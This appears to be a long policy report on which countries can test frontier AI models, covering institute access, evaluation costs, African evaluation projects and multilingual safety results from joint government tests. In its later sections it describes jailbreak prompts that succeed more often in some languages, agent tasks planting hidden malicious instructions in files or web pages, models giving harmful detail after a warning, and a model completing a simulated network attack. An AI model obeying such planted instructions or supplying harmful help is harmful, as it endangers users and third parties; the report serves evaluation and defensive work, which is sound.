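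Institutes with money and staff still need access to models. Among the ten, only the EU's AI Office is also a regulator, so it can demand information from developers and penalise those who break the law. According to Digital Watch, the other institutes had no such authority when they began. They have depended largely on companies agreeing to give them access, so even a well-funded institute in a rich country may be working on terms set by a developer.

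### India, New York and other outsiders

India is the largest lower-income country outside the network, and it is hard to say how much testing it can do. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) covers a debate over whether the country needs independent testing and binding oversight, and lists an IndiaAI Safety Institute among its subjects. A week later, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion piece, warned that others would otherwise define AI safety for the developing world. Its title suggests that India does not yet have a body doing what the British institute does. It seems safest to say that India has an institute in name, but that its ability to test is unproven.

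Indian evaluators also have too few home-grown benchmarks, according to Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The network's joint tests covered Hindi and Telugu in 2025, but no Indian institute took part, so others chose the tasks and scoring rules for two languages that together have hundreds of millions of speakers.

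IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that India wanted access to Project Glasswing, run by the American developer Anthropic, to look for weaknesses in its own critical digital infrastructure. Using the AI to test its systems would help India protect its computer networks, but India would not learn how safe the model itself is. The talks were also with the US government, so both a foreign company and a foreign state had a say in whether India got access.

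China is also outside the network. Elsewhere, regional governments have started to set up their own testers. *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026) describes a state-run centre that is to test the most advanced systems independently. If it does, New York will have a public tester of frontier models, which most national governments lack.

### Private testers and ISO/IEC 42001

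Private groups do some of the most demanding evaluation work. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who use or train them. Any evaluator, including a government one, needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

In 2025, an association called the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside testing of AI models. Testers should have adequate access to the model, enough computing power and time to explore unexpected results, and freedom to choose their methods and present their findings. Adan and colleagues note that organisations that already had the infrastructure did most of the drafting of standards like this. That doesn't make the conditions wrong, but a university team in Kampala may fail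 them for reasons unrelated to its competence.

Certification is a separate business. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, was published in December 2023 and covers a company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal checks for its AI work. A certifier examines the documents, interviews staff and decides whether the company meets the requirements. The British standards organisation BSI obtained accreditation in January 2026, apparently for certificates of this kind.

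ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for AI systems. Suppose two firms sell chatbots that advise clinics on drug doses, and one chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 questions and the other once in 50. Both firms could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if each had assessed the risks, put someone in charge and followed its own procedures. The certificate still has some value, since a firm with a working procedure is more likely to notice that its chatbot is failing.

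The client also chooses and pays the certifier, just as the Indian factories chose and paid the pollution auditors who under-reported their emissions. Accreditation should reduce the certifier's temptation to go easy on a client, but it probably can't remove that temptation.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

A country can take part in an evaluation without being able to carry one out. Adan and colleagues, from Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and the Centre for AI Security and Access, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation requires.

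Design authority includes content authority and framework authority. Content authority means contributing tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules. Framework authority means setting those rules, such as which harms count and how to measure them. In a test of whether an AI agent will help with fraud, a team with content authority might write a scenario about a fake bank message, while a team with framework authority decides which responses count as helping the fraudster.

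Power is the first part of a framework they call PAAI. The other parts are access (the terms on which an evaluator gets its resources), adequacy (whether the test is rigorous and suits its setting) and independence. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, run the test, publish the result and keep going without anyone else's approval. Splitting power in two gives four possible arrangements:

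| Configuration | Who has design authority | Who has infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Kenya's institute in the test of AI agents |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or there is no infrastructure | AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, wholly or partly | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
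| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office in the test of AI agents |

The distinction is useful because a country can "lack capacity" in very different ways. More computing power would help a team that already designs good tests much more than a team whose partners make all the decisions.

The labels are less neutral than the definitions. "Extractive collaboration" implies taking something and giving little back, but the category only requires that outsiders held the infrastructure and at least part of the design. Kenyan staff gained authorship and presumably experience from the joint tests. The word "collaboration" hardly fits another project with the same label, which had no African participants.

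### Twelve projects in Africa

To see how authority is divided in practice, Adan and colleagues searched for AI evaluations concerning African languages, institutions or users between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed:

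| Project | What the team examined | Design | Infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test of languages | Safety of two models in ten languages | External | External | None |
| Joint test of agents | Fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks | Partly African | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
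| University of Barcelona | A model for fetal ultrasound scans | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | 15 kinds of task in 64 languages | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three translated tests in 17 languages | African | External | Partial |
| Qhala | Flaws in OpenAI's HealthBench, a medical benchmark | African | None used | For the critique only |
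| Rwandan review | Published studies of AI in universities | African | None used | For the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI | Its own small model for five African languages | African | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | Opinions expressed in tweets in five languages | African | African | High |

The Barcelona project shows a gap that hardware would not have closed, because expertise and decisions stayed in Spain. The researchers trained a model on Spanish ultrasound images, checked it on Danish ones and then tried it on scans of 120 patients in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria. After they adapted it using a few local patients, it scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They needed only one ordinary graphics card. The paper credits ten co-authors from African institutions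 with collecting images but gives no African site a part in the design or the analysis.

The South African universities behind SAfriSenti did almost everything themselves with no dedicated funding. They collected more than 115,000 tweets, found native speakers to help label them, and used university computers plus some paid cloud services. Their main limit was the number of volunteers. Uganda's Sunbird AI needed about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for this through a grant but had no say in the study's design.

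Uhura shows how closely a tester can be tied to the company whose product it tests. Masakhane, an African research community, designed the benchmark, translated English questions by hand, and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team still published freely, but it could only send inputs and read outputs, and the companies could have ended its access at any time.

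These projects do not make it likely that an African team could evaluate a frontier model independently. SAfriSenti and Sunbird AI, the two projects with high independence, tested models that they had trained or adapted themselves, so they did not need access from a rival or supplier. The projects that examined leading commercial models depended on the companies that sell them. No project documents access to the internals of a proprietary model or to an unreleased version. The difference between "high" and "partial" independence may therefore reflect what a team chose to test as much as who controlled its computers.

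Adan and colleagues conclude that independence depends on infrastructure authority. They concede that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But they also report that, in the cases they studied, design authority alone never produced more than partial independence.

The independence ratings also follow from the definitions. A project counts as partially independent if it controls its design and publications but depends on infrastructure that someone could withdraw. To count as highly independent, it must also control execution. A team that designs a test and runs it on someone else's infrastructure will therefore always be rated partially independent, however much freedom it has in practice, and adding more projects would not change that. A real test would need a separate measure of independence, such as whether teams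 had published findings that embarrassed their suppliers, or how often they lost access afterwards.

The classification of some projects is also debatable. Under the stated rule, a charitable grant counts as the evaluator's own infrastructure while the money lasts, and credits from a technology company count as partial control. Lelapa AI used free Microsoft credits and is classified as having partial control. AfroBench used credits from Google and OpenAI, but its infrastructure is classified as external. This difference may be justified, since AfroBench's foreign partners also provided infrastructure and Lelapa AI could turn to its investors. But a strict reading of the rule would move AfroBench from dependent innovation to constrained independence.

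The evidence is stronger for the individual cases than for the general claim. All 12 projects ran on temporary resources, and none of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents every condition in AEF-1. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that few academic evaluations anywhere would document them all. They also describe the sample as a map of visible projects, not a census, so it would omit any government test that nobody wrote up publicly.

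### Who led the joint tests, and who ran the models

Africa has few AI resources of any kind, so the pattern there might just reflect poverty. To check, Adan and colleagues looked at the network's three published joint tests, in which most participants are rich countries. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one of Meta's models on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, included a test in ten languages led by Singapore and Japan and a cybersecurity test led by the United Kingdom. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive data, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity.

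The researchers made one record for each member in each exercise. That gives 29, because the United States sat out the test of agents. The pilot's report names only the three leaders, however, so seven of the records contain no known role. The table gives each member's main role, where "language work" means translating, judging or analysing material in particular languages:

| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
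|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Comments | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not known | Led and ran models | Language work |
| Australia | Not known | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not known | Supplied a benchmark | Wrote tasks and ran models |
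| South Korea | Not known | Language work | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not known | Comments | Ran models |
| Canada | Not known | Language work | Language work |
| Kenya | Not known | Language work | Wrote tasks |

In all eight cases, the participant that led an exercise also ran models in it. Among the other participants, one of seven ran models in February 2025 and four of seven did in July. The network was apparently sharing out more of the practical work, but Kenya's institute did not get any of it.

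For the February exercise, the institutes discussed the categories of harm together. Singapore then ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two models on Moonshot, a testing platform it had built, and wrote the annotators' guide for judging the answers. Kenya's staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them.

Kenya did much more in July. Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the software tools an agent would need to attempt them. France was the only other member to contribute new tasks without leading. Kenya also translated the test data into Kiswahili, checked results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on Moonshot, using its own scoring instructions. Each of the two resulting papers lists four Kenyan authors, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise.

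Kenya had therefore gained content authority within five months, but not framework or infrastructure authority. Adan and colleagues point out that four non-leading members made substantial design contributions in July, and that Kenya was the only one of the four that didn't run models. This comparison is a little unfair to Kenya's partners, because South Korea's recorded design contribution was running the tests with different model sizes and settings, which it could not have done without running models.

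### Was Kenya's role a matter of money?

Adan and colleagues take Canada's case as evidence that income alone does not explain who runs models. Canada is a rich country whose institute started with C$50 million, but it has no recorded model runs either. In February its staff translated and checked the Cantonese and Farsi material and wrote the analyses, and in July they worked on Farsi and on the cybersecurity results. If anything, Canada did less than Kenya, since it contributed no new tasks.

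They are right about that, but the table can't show that income is unimportant. Eight of the nine richer members ran a model at least once, and the one lower-income member, Kenya, never did. If the two members that never ran a model had been chosen at random, Kenya would have had a 20% chance of being one of them, so one country is too few to tell whether income made a difference. Income may also matter more at an earlier stage, because nearly all lower-income countries are missing from the table.

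The other rich members' records give another reason not to treat a member's role as a measure of its ability. Japan ran its own tests in February but has none on record for July, when its staff did translation, annotation and analysis much as Kenya's did. Japan surely hadn't lost the ability to run tests in five months. The United States went from running a 14-language benchmark in the pilot to commenting on the cybersecurity analysis in February. France and South Korea moved in the opposite direction. Members seem to have divided the work differently each time, for reasons the published documents don't give.

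Adan and colleagues count a run only if a public document mentions it, so a blank in the records does not mean that nothing happened. The leaders had the largest part in these exercises, and the reports may describe their work more fully than anyone else's. Adan and colleagues rate the evidence high for both of Kenya's roles but only medium for Canada's in February, because that information came from a summary. The two later exercises also appear among the 12 African projects, so the joint tests are not an independent check on the African findings.

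Kenya's institute may have been unable to run the tests, or the members may have agreed that it should handle only Kiswahili, which no other member could do well. Some facts suggest a real constraint. According to Adan and colleagues, the institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but public documents don't show that it has its own computing power. It didn't need a developer's permission in February, because both models in the language test were open-weight and available to download.

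The scoring gives Kenya a practical reason to want more control. Automated judges in the July exercise disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the judges' mistakes but had no recorded authority to change the judges. French staff ran their own variations and tried alternative judge instructions. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they negotiated their roles, which could show whether Kenya ever asked to run its own tasks.

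## Will AI evaluation concentrate in a few countries?

Only a few governments test the most advanced AI models before release, and that will probably stay true as long as developers choose who gets early access. More countries could test models that anyone can buy or download. Many of these tests cost a few hundred dollars or less in model fees, but finding people who can judge the answers is harder than covering the fees.

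### Models that outsiders can't test

Developers mostly give governments early access to models by voluntary agreement. A developer has little reason to negotiate with a hundred governments, since every extra tester takes up staff time and adds to the risk of a leak. Malawi has little of the United States' ability to offer developers cooperation or threaten them with regulation.

In 2026 some models stayed restricted even after their developers had announced them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which it calls the world's strongest model for cybersecurity, to a limited group in an arrangement that involved the US government. The company said it would widen access later through a programme for trusted users. Britain's AISI had been able to test an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. A country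 without access to the model can't repeat that test, even if it has the money to do so.

A government without access to a restricted model could wait about half a year, then download an open-weight model and study roughly the same level of hacking skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models released in 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. But the government would learn little about the restricted model's safeguards, and AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April 2026.

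Early access matters less when the developer is about to publish the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that came out on 16 July, with its weights due by 27 July. If the developer kept to that schedule, the British and American testers had a head start of at most 11 days.

### Why agent tests are expensive

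Companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually reads the task and everything that has happened so far. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, about 97% of the tokens were text that the model read rather than wrote.

The cost of an evaluation depends on the length of its tasks and the price of the model. *RoTA-Bench* (2026) tests spatial reasoning, and *AutoformBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *EarlyEval* (2026) compiles the costs of several software-engineering tests, including SWE-bench Multimodal. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiles the costs of many other tests, including PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research.

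| Test | One evaluation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | 40 tasks, five attempts each | $0.78 to $2.98 on open-weight models, or about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's list price |
| *RoTA-Bench* | 100 tasks | $29 on GPT-5.6 Luna, $359 on GPT-6 Astra |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | One pass | Over $2,200 on the most expensive of three models |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers | About $9,500, including grading |
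| *AutoformBench* | 341 problems | No more than $68,200 per model, given a limit of $200 per problem |

Costs in the upper part of this range already stop well-funded researchers from running some tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left one model out of a web-browsing test because including it would have cost about $20,000.

Longer tasks will push costs up further. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. AISI paid roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run on Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, a one-billion-token run would cost about $850, and ten attempts would cost about $8,500.

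A tester can save money by stopping the agent early, but the result may then dangerously underestimate what the model can do. When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the longest hacking task that the best models could reliably complete rose from about two hours to 14. The difference was larger in *AutoformBench*, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 problems when it could use tools and revise its work, but only six when it had to answer in a single request. An institute in a poor country that could afford only the single-request test would have concluded that the model was nearly useless at the task.

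Some subjects take less computing to test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual limit. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program, and much less when it gets no feedback. A health ministry testing a chatbot's advice may therefore get a sound result without spending much.

The cost of a test also depends on how many times it is run. The nine-model, nine-benchmark leaderboard cost about $40,000 to run once, so running it eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs can reveal a lot about reliability. On one customer-service test, agents that succeed 60% of the time complete the same task eight times in a row only 25% of the time. But in *AutoformBench*, two models each got the same result in all three runs on 69 of 72 problems. An evaluator could run a small trial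 first and pay for more runs only if the results vary.

### Specialists and secure facilities

Few people know how to run these tests well, so funding alone is not enough. METR is one of the best-known evaluators in the world, yet its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the organisation may measure some models late, or skip them, because of its limited capacity. A new institute in Dhaka or Lusaka would hire from the same small pool of people and compete with AI companies that can pay far more.

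Experience also saves money, because a beginner could easily choose a setup that works no better than a much cheaper one. On the web-browsing test mentioned above, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

Tests of dangerous abilities need secure facilities too. To test an agent that attacks computers, testers should build a network cut off from real ones. The attack that Mythos Preview completed runs across about 20 simulated machines. Tests on biological weapons may involve information that governments won't share with foreign testers, and AISI keeps many of its hacking tasks private. Other countries would find these tests the hardest to copy.

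### Who has the computing power?

Only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need, according to a UN Development Programme figure that Adan and colleagues cite. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes high-performance computing as highly concentrated among a few governments and companies. India has tried to change this by paying for access to about 18,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Private firms own the machines, and the government decides who may use them and subsidises up to 40% of the price. Few lower-income countries could afford to do the same, but South Africa's national computing centre also serves researchers elsewhere in southern Africa.

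This inequality matters much more for building AI than for testing it. Uganda's Sunbird AI used about 20 GPU-hours for its speech-recognition study, as described earlier. India's pool could supply that in

20 / 18,000 hours = 4 seconds.

At a typical price of $2.50 an hour, renting a high-end processor for the same 20 hours would cost $50. Sunbird's recordings took much more work, since the team prepared 270 hours of training audio and nearly 7,000 test samples.

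A country also can't run a closed model on its own processors. The developer runs the model on its own or rented servers, and testers send their questions there. National computing power makes evaluators more independent only when they test open-weight models or models built in their own country.

### Free tests, free tools and cheaper models

Anyone can download a public AI benchmark in minutes, whereas a country that wants to test milk has to buy its own instruments. Good software for running benchmarks is also free. Britain's AISI publishes Inspect, and Singapore publishes Moonshot, which it used in the joint tests. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific agents, builds on Inspect and adds the cost accounting it lacked.

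Standard question-and-answer benchmarks can also be shortened considerably. One group cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated models' scores with an error of about 2%. AfroBench has a smaller edition, made to be cheaper to run. Agent tests are harder to shorten, and the best method so far reduces them only to between half and about a third of their original size.

Short tests work well for ranking models but badly for finding rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions, a test of 60 questions will miss the problem with probability

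0.99⁶⁰ = 55%.

A regulator worried about rare but serious harm still needs thousands of questions, or a good idea of where to look.

The freedom to copy benchmarks could concentrate control over their design. Translating an English benchmark is much easier than writing a new one, and several of the African projects translated English ones. If every country runs the same few tests, a handful of institutions will decide what counts as a good answer.

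Model prices fall quickly, at least for a fixed level of ability. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on engineering-simulation software, GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra but cost 78 cents a task instead of $4.26. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only in September. New versions of a top model can also be cheaper. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports a 20% price cut from the previous generation.

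An evaluator can't find out whether GPT-6 Astra is safe by testing GPT-6.2 Sol. Falling prices help those who test older or cheaper models, which may well be the ones clinics and schools in poorer countries use. But longer tasks can cancel out the savings for those who test each new leading model.

Open-weight models are often the cheapest to test. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token hacking test would cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 on Claude Opus 4.6. But in the research tasks of *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.70 a question, compared with $2.21 for Claude Fable 5.2. Running the largest open-weight models locally also takes several high-end processors, so a small institute may end up renting them from a foreign cloud company. Once an institute has downloaded a model, however, the developer cannot take it back.

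### Living on credits

African teams have found resources for evaluation in different ways. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti used their own computers and paid for extra time on Google Colab and Amazon's cloud. The IrokoBench team relied on five short-term sources: computing credits from Oracle, OpenAI's programme for researchers, a Google academic programme, a grant from the AI company Cohere and money from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets. The team had to apply for each separately.

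Adan and colleagues compiled the published terms of such programmes as they stood in December 2025:

| Provider | How long support lasts | Rules on publishing results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One project, with renewal at the company's discretion | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | One project, then a new application | Not disclosed |
| Google | Until the credits expire, then a new competition | Not disclosed |
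| Microsoft | The length of the credit agreement | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | 12 months, then a new competition | Not disclosed |
| Lacuna Fund | One grant cycle | Data and results must be public |
| Hewlett Foundation | One grant cycle, possibly several years | Generally permissive |

None of these programmes renews automatically, which makes them a poor basis for ongoing monitoring. To monitor a model, a team has to repeat the same test whenever the developer changes the model. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. A team whose credits ran out in August could have tested the first version but not the last, so it could not have compared them.

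The commercial programmes also let the company under test decide whether the tester can continue. Because the companies don't disclose their rules on publishing results, a team can't know in advance whether it will lose the next round of credits if it reports an embarrassing result. This uncertainty can make researchers cautious even if no company threatens them.

Testers who pay the ordinary price don't have to submit an application, but a company can still close their accounts. Prices are in dollars, so a fall in the Kenyan shilling makes the same test more expensive in Nairobi. A multi-year foundation grant comes closest to the lasting support that monitoring requires, but it also ends eventually.

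### Two tests and their bills

A hypothetical health ministry wants to know how often two chatbots give dangerous answers in its national language. It has 6,000 prompts, about as many as the February 2025 joint test used for all ten of its languages. Each prompt is 500 tokens long and each answer is 1,000. The ministry tests Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It also tests GPT-6 Astra, for which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported prices of $10 and $50 in September.

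Each model reads 3 million tokens and writes 6 million:

Claude Fable 5.2: 3 × $8 + 6 × $40 = $264

GPT-6 Astra: 3 × $10 + 6 × $50 = $330

The two models together cost $594. People then score the answers, at three minutes each:

6,000 × 2 × 3 minutes = 600 hours

The work takes one person 15 weeks full-time, or five people three weeks. Labor costs more than the models at any wage above 99 cents an hour. At $5 an hour, labor costs $3,000, or 83% of the total, and at $20 an hour it costs $12,000, or 95%.

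The length of the answers is a guess, and models that reason before they reply may produce many more tokens. If the answers were five times as long, running the models would cost $2,754, and scoring at $5 an hour would still be slightly more than half the bill. Translating the prompts, or having two people score each answer, would add labour. An AI judge would be much cheaper, but automated judges in the joint tests were least reliable in languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili.

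By comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* documents that model's run through the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of demanding tests. The model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million. This ratio of about 100 to 1 is typical of agents working through long tasks.

The price depends heavily on caching. When an agent sends the same text again, Anthropic can retrieve a stored copy and charge only $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. The table shows the bill for three possible shares of stored text, leaving out the fee for storing it:

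| Share of input retrieved from storage | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $226,400 | $11,000 | $237,400 |
| 95% | $16,697 | $11,000 | $27,697 |
| All | $5,660 | $11,000 | $16,660 |

The true figure is probably near the lower end, because agents repeat most of what they send.

Model fees are the largest cost here. In *AutoformBench*, a program checks the proofs, so nobody has to read thousands of answers. If a specialist spent 100 hours at $50 an hour setting up a test like this and examining the records, the $5,000 would be less than the model fees in every row. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task at $26.54, so ten attempts at one such task would cost about $265, almost exactly what the ministry would pay to put all 6,000 of its prompts to the same model.

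Poorer countries have an advantage in the ministry's test, where most of the money goes on local wages and speakers of the language live nearby, but not in the agent test, because Anthropic charges the same prices in Lilongwe and London.

### Which tests will concentrate?

| Type of test | Main obstacle | Likely to concentrate? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased or restricted models | The developer's permission | Yes |
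| Dangerous skills at the frontier | Specialists, private tests and secure facilities | Yes |
| Long agent tasks on models already on sale | Model fees and specialists | Partly |
| Open-weight models | Hardware for the largest ones | Only for the largest |
| Public benchmarks on models already on sale | Few, since the tests are free | No |
| Answers in local languages | Native speakers' time | No |

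Extra money would help a poor country least in the first two rows, where developers would have to admit more testers or governments with power over them would have to require it. Evaluation could also become concentrated in other rows if companies restrict more of their models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Agent tests are harder to predict. Almost any government could afford $28,000 for one evaluation, but a programme that tested ten models eight times each would cost about $2.2 million at that price. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, similarly suggests that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. Several countries could share that cost, and many could run a smaller set of tasks chosen for the systems they use, though they may find it harder to recruit staff than to raise the money.

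Tests in local languages could spread widely and would be hard to centralise. Singapore ran the models for the joint language test, but it still needed Kenyans to judge the Kiswahili answers. The obstacle may be a lack of customers. A university team could have the prompts, the software and the native speakers and still find nobody willing to pay for 600 hours of scoring, just as some laboratories never open because too few firms ask for tests.

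## Do safety results hold in other languages and settings?

A health ministry that can't pay for 600 hours of scoring could rely on a developer's English results, or have another AI model score answers in the ministry's language. English results give a rough idea of how a model handles harmful requests in other languages, but they can miss serious weaknesses. *All Languages Matter* introduced a safety benchmark in ten languages in 2023, and since at least then researchers have found that models often refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English. Automated scoring is riskier than relying on English results, because it can pass answers that a native speaker would fail.

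### Ten languages, two models

The international network's joint test of February 2025 compared safety results in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but call them Model A and Model B without saying which is which.

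The English test had 699 prompts, including 251 jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions) and 148 prompts about private information. The rest covered violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, with 100 prompts each. The members used people and machines to translate the prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Reviewers marked an answer acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm.

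On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of Model B's. The share of acceptable answers was slightly lower in most other languages than in English, but always within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the language. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points on one type of harm.

The averages also hide large differences between types of harm. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean have far more digital text than Kiswahili, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain the weak results. On privacy, English scored below some other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for Model A and 14 points for Model B.

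South Korea's institute compared how models responded to the same jailbreaks in Korean and in English. In 127 cases the attack worked in only one of the two languages, 98 times in Korean and 29 times in English. A regulator in Seoul that relied on the English results would have missed the 98 Korean cases.

These numbers are only indicative. They come from a single run in each language, most languages had few reviewers, and both models were old by late 2026.

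### When the scorer is wrong

A third AI model also scored every answer, so the members could compare its verdicts with those of their reviewers:

| Language | Share of answers on which the scorer and reviewers disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |

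The scorer disagreed with people more often in French than in Kiswahili, so it did not simply get worse as languages became less common online. Its results in Cantonese may look better than they should, because the Cantonese test left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

Most often, the scorer accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The scorer passed this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer failed it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

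South Korea's four human reviewers disagreed with one another in several cases, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The rate of disagreement between the scorer and the reviewers therefore reflects the reviewers' mistakes as well as the scorer's. It also doesn't show whether the scorer is too strict or too lenient.

Suppose that 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are dangerous, that human reviewers identify all of them correctly, and that a ministry can choose between two automated scorers:

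| | Lenient scorer | Strict scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers it misses | 120 | 20 |
| Safe answers it marks as dangerous | 20 | 120 |
| Total it marks as dangerous | 100 | 300 |
| Disagreements with reviewers | 140 | 140 |

Both scorers disagree with people 14% of the time. The strict one makes the chatbot look worse than it is, but staff will discover the false alarms when they read the flagged answers. The lenient one rates 90% of answers as safe, so the ministry may approve the chatbot and stop looking for problems. An accurate score of 80% would be much more useful, because the ministry would know it had a problem to fix.

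Checking only the flagged answers doesn't solve this. Staff would confirm that 80 of the 100 answers the lenient scorer flagged are dangerous, but they would miss the 120 dangerous answers among the 900 it passed. If they also read a random 100 of those 900, they should find about 13 dangerous answers.

A random sample that people have marked also makes it possible to correct the overall result:

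true share = (reported share − f) / (c − f)

Here c is the share of dangerous answers that the scorer catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. For the lenient scorer, c is 80 / 200 = 40% and f is 20 / 800 = 2.5%, so the corrected share is

(10% − 2.5%) / (40% − 2.5%) = 20%.

The sample has to be in the language of the test. If the same scorer caught 90% of dangerous answers in English and the ministry used that figure, it would estimate that 8.6% of answers were dangerous, less than half the true share. In the ministry's test described earlier, people could mark a random tenth of the answers in 60 hours instead of 600. That's still a lot of work, but the result would be much more reliable.

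### Agents in nine languages

Scoring is harder when an AI agent carries out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's July 2025 test of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The test dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi, leaving nine languages with 156 tasks each.

Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were vague or had a concealed risk, such as a request to send information to someone whose name matched several contacts. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions could not affect real accounts.

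The larger, closed agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with an average of 46%. The smaller, open-weight agent passed between 14% and 35%, with an average of 23%. Overall, pass rates were slightly higher in English, but only because of the larger agent. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

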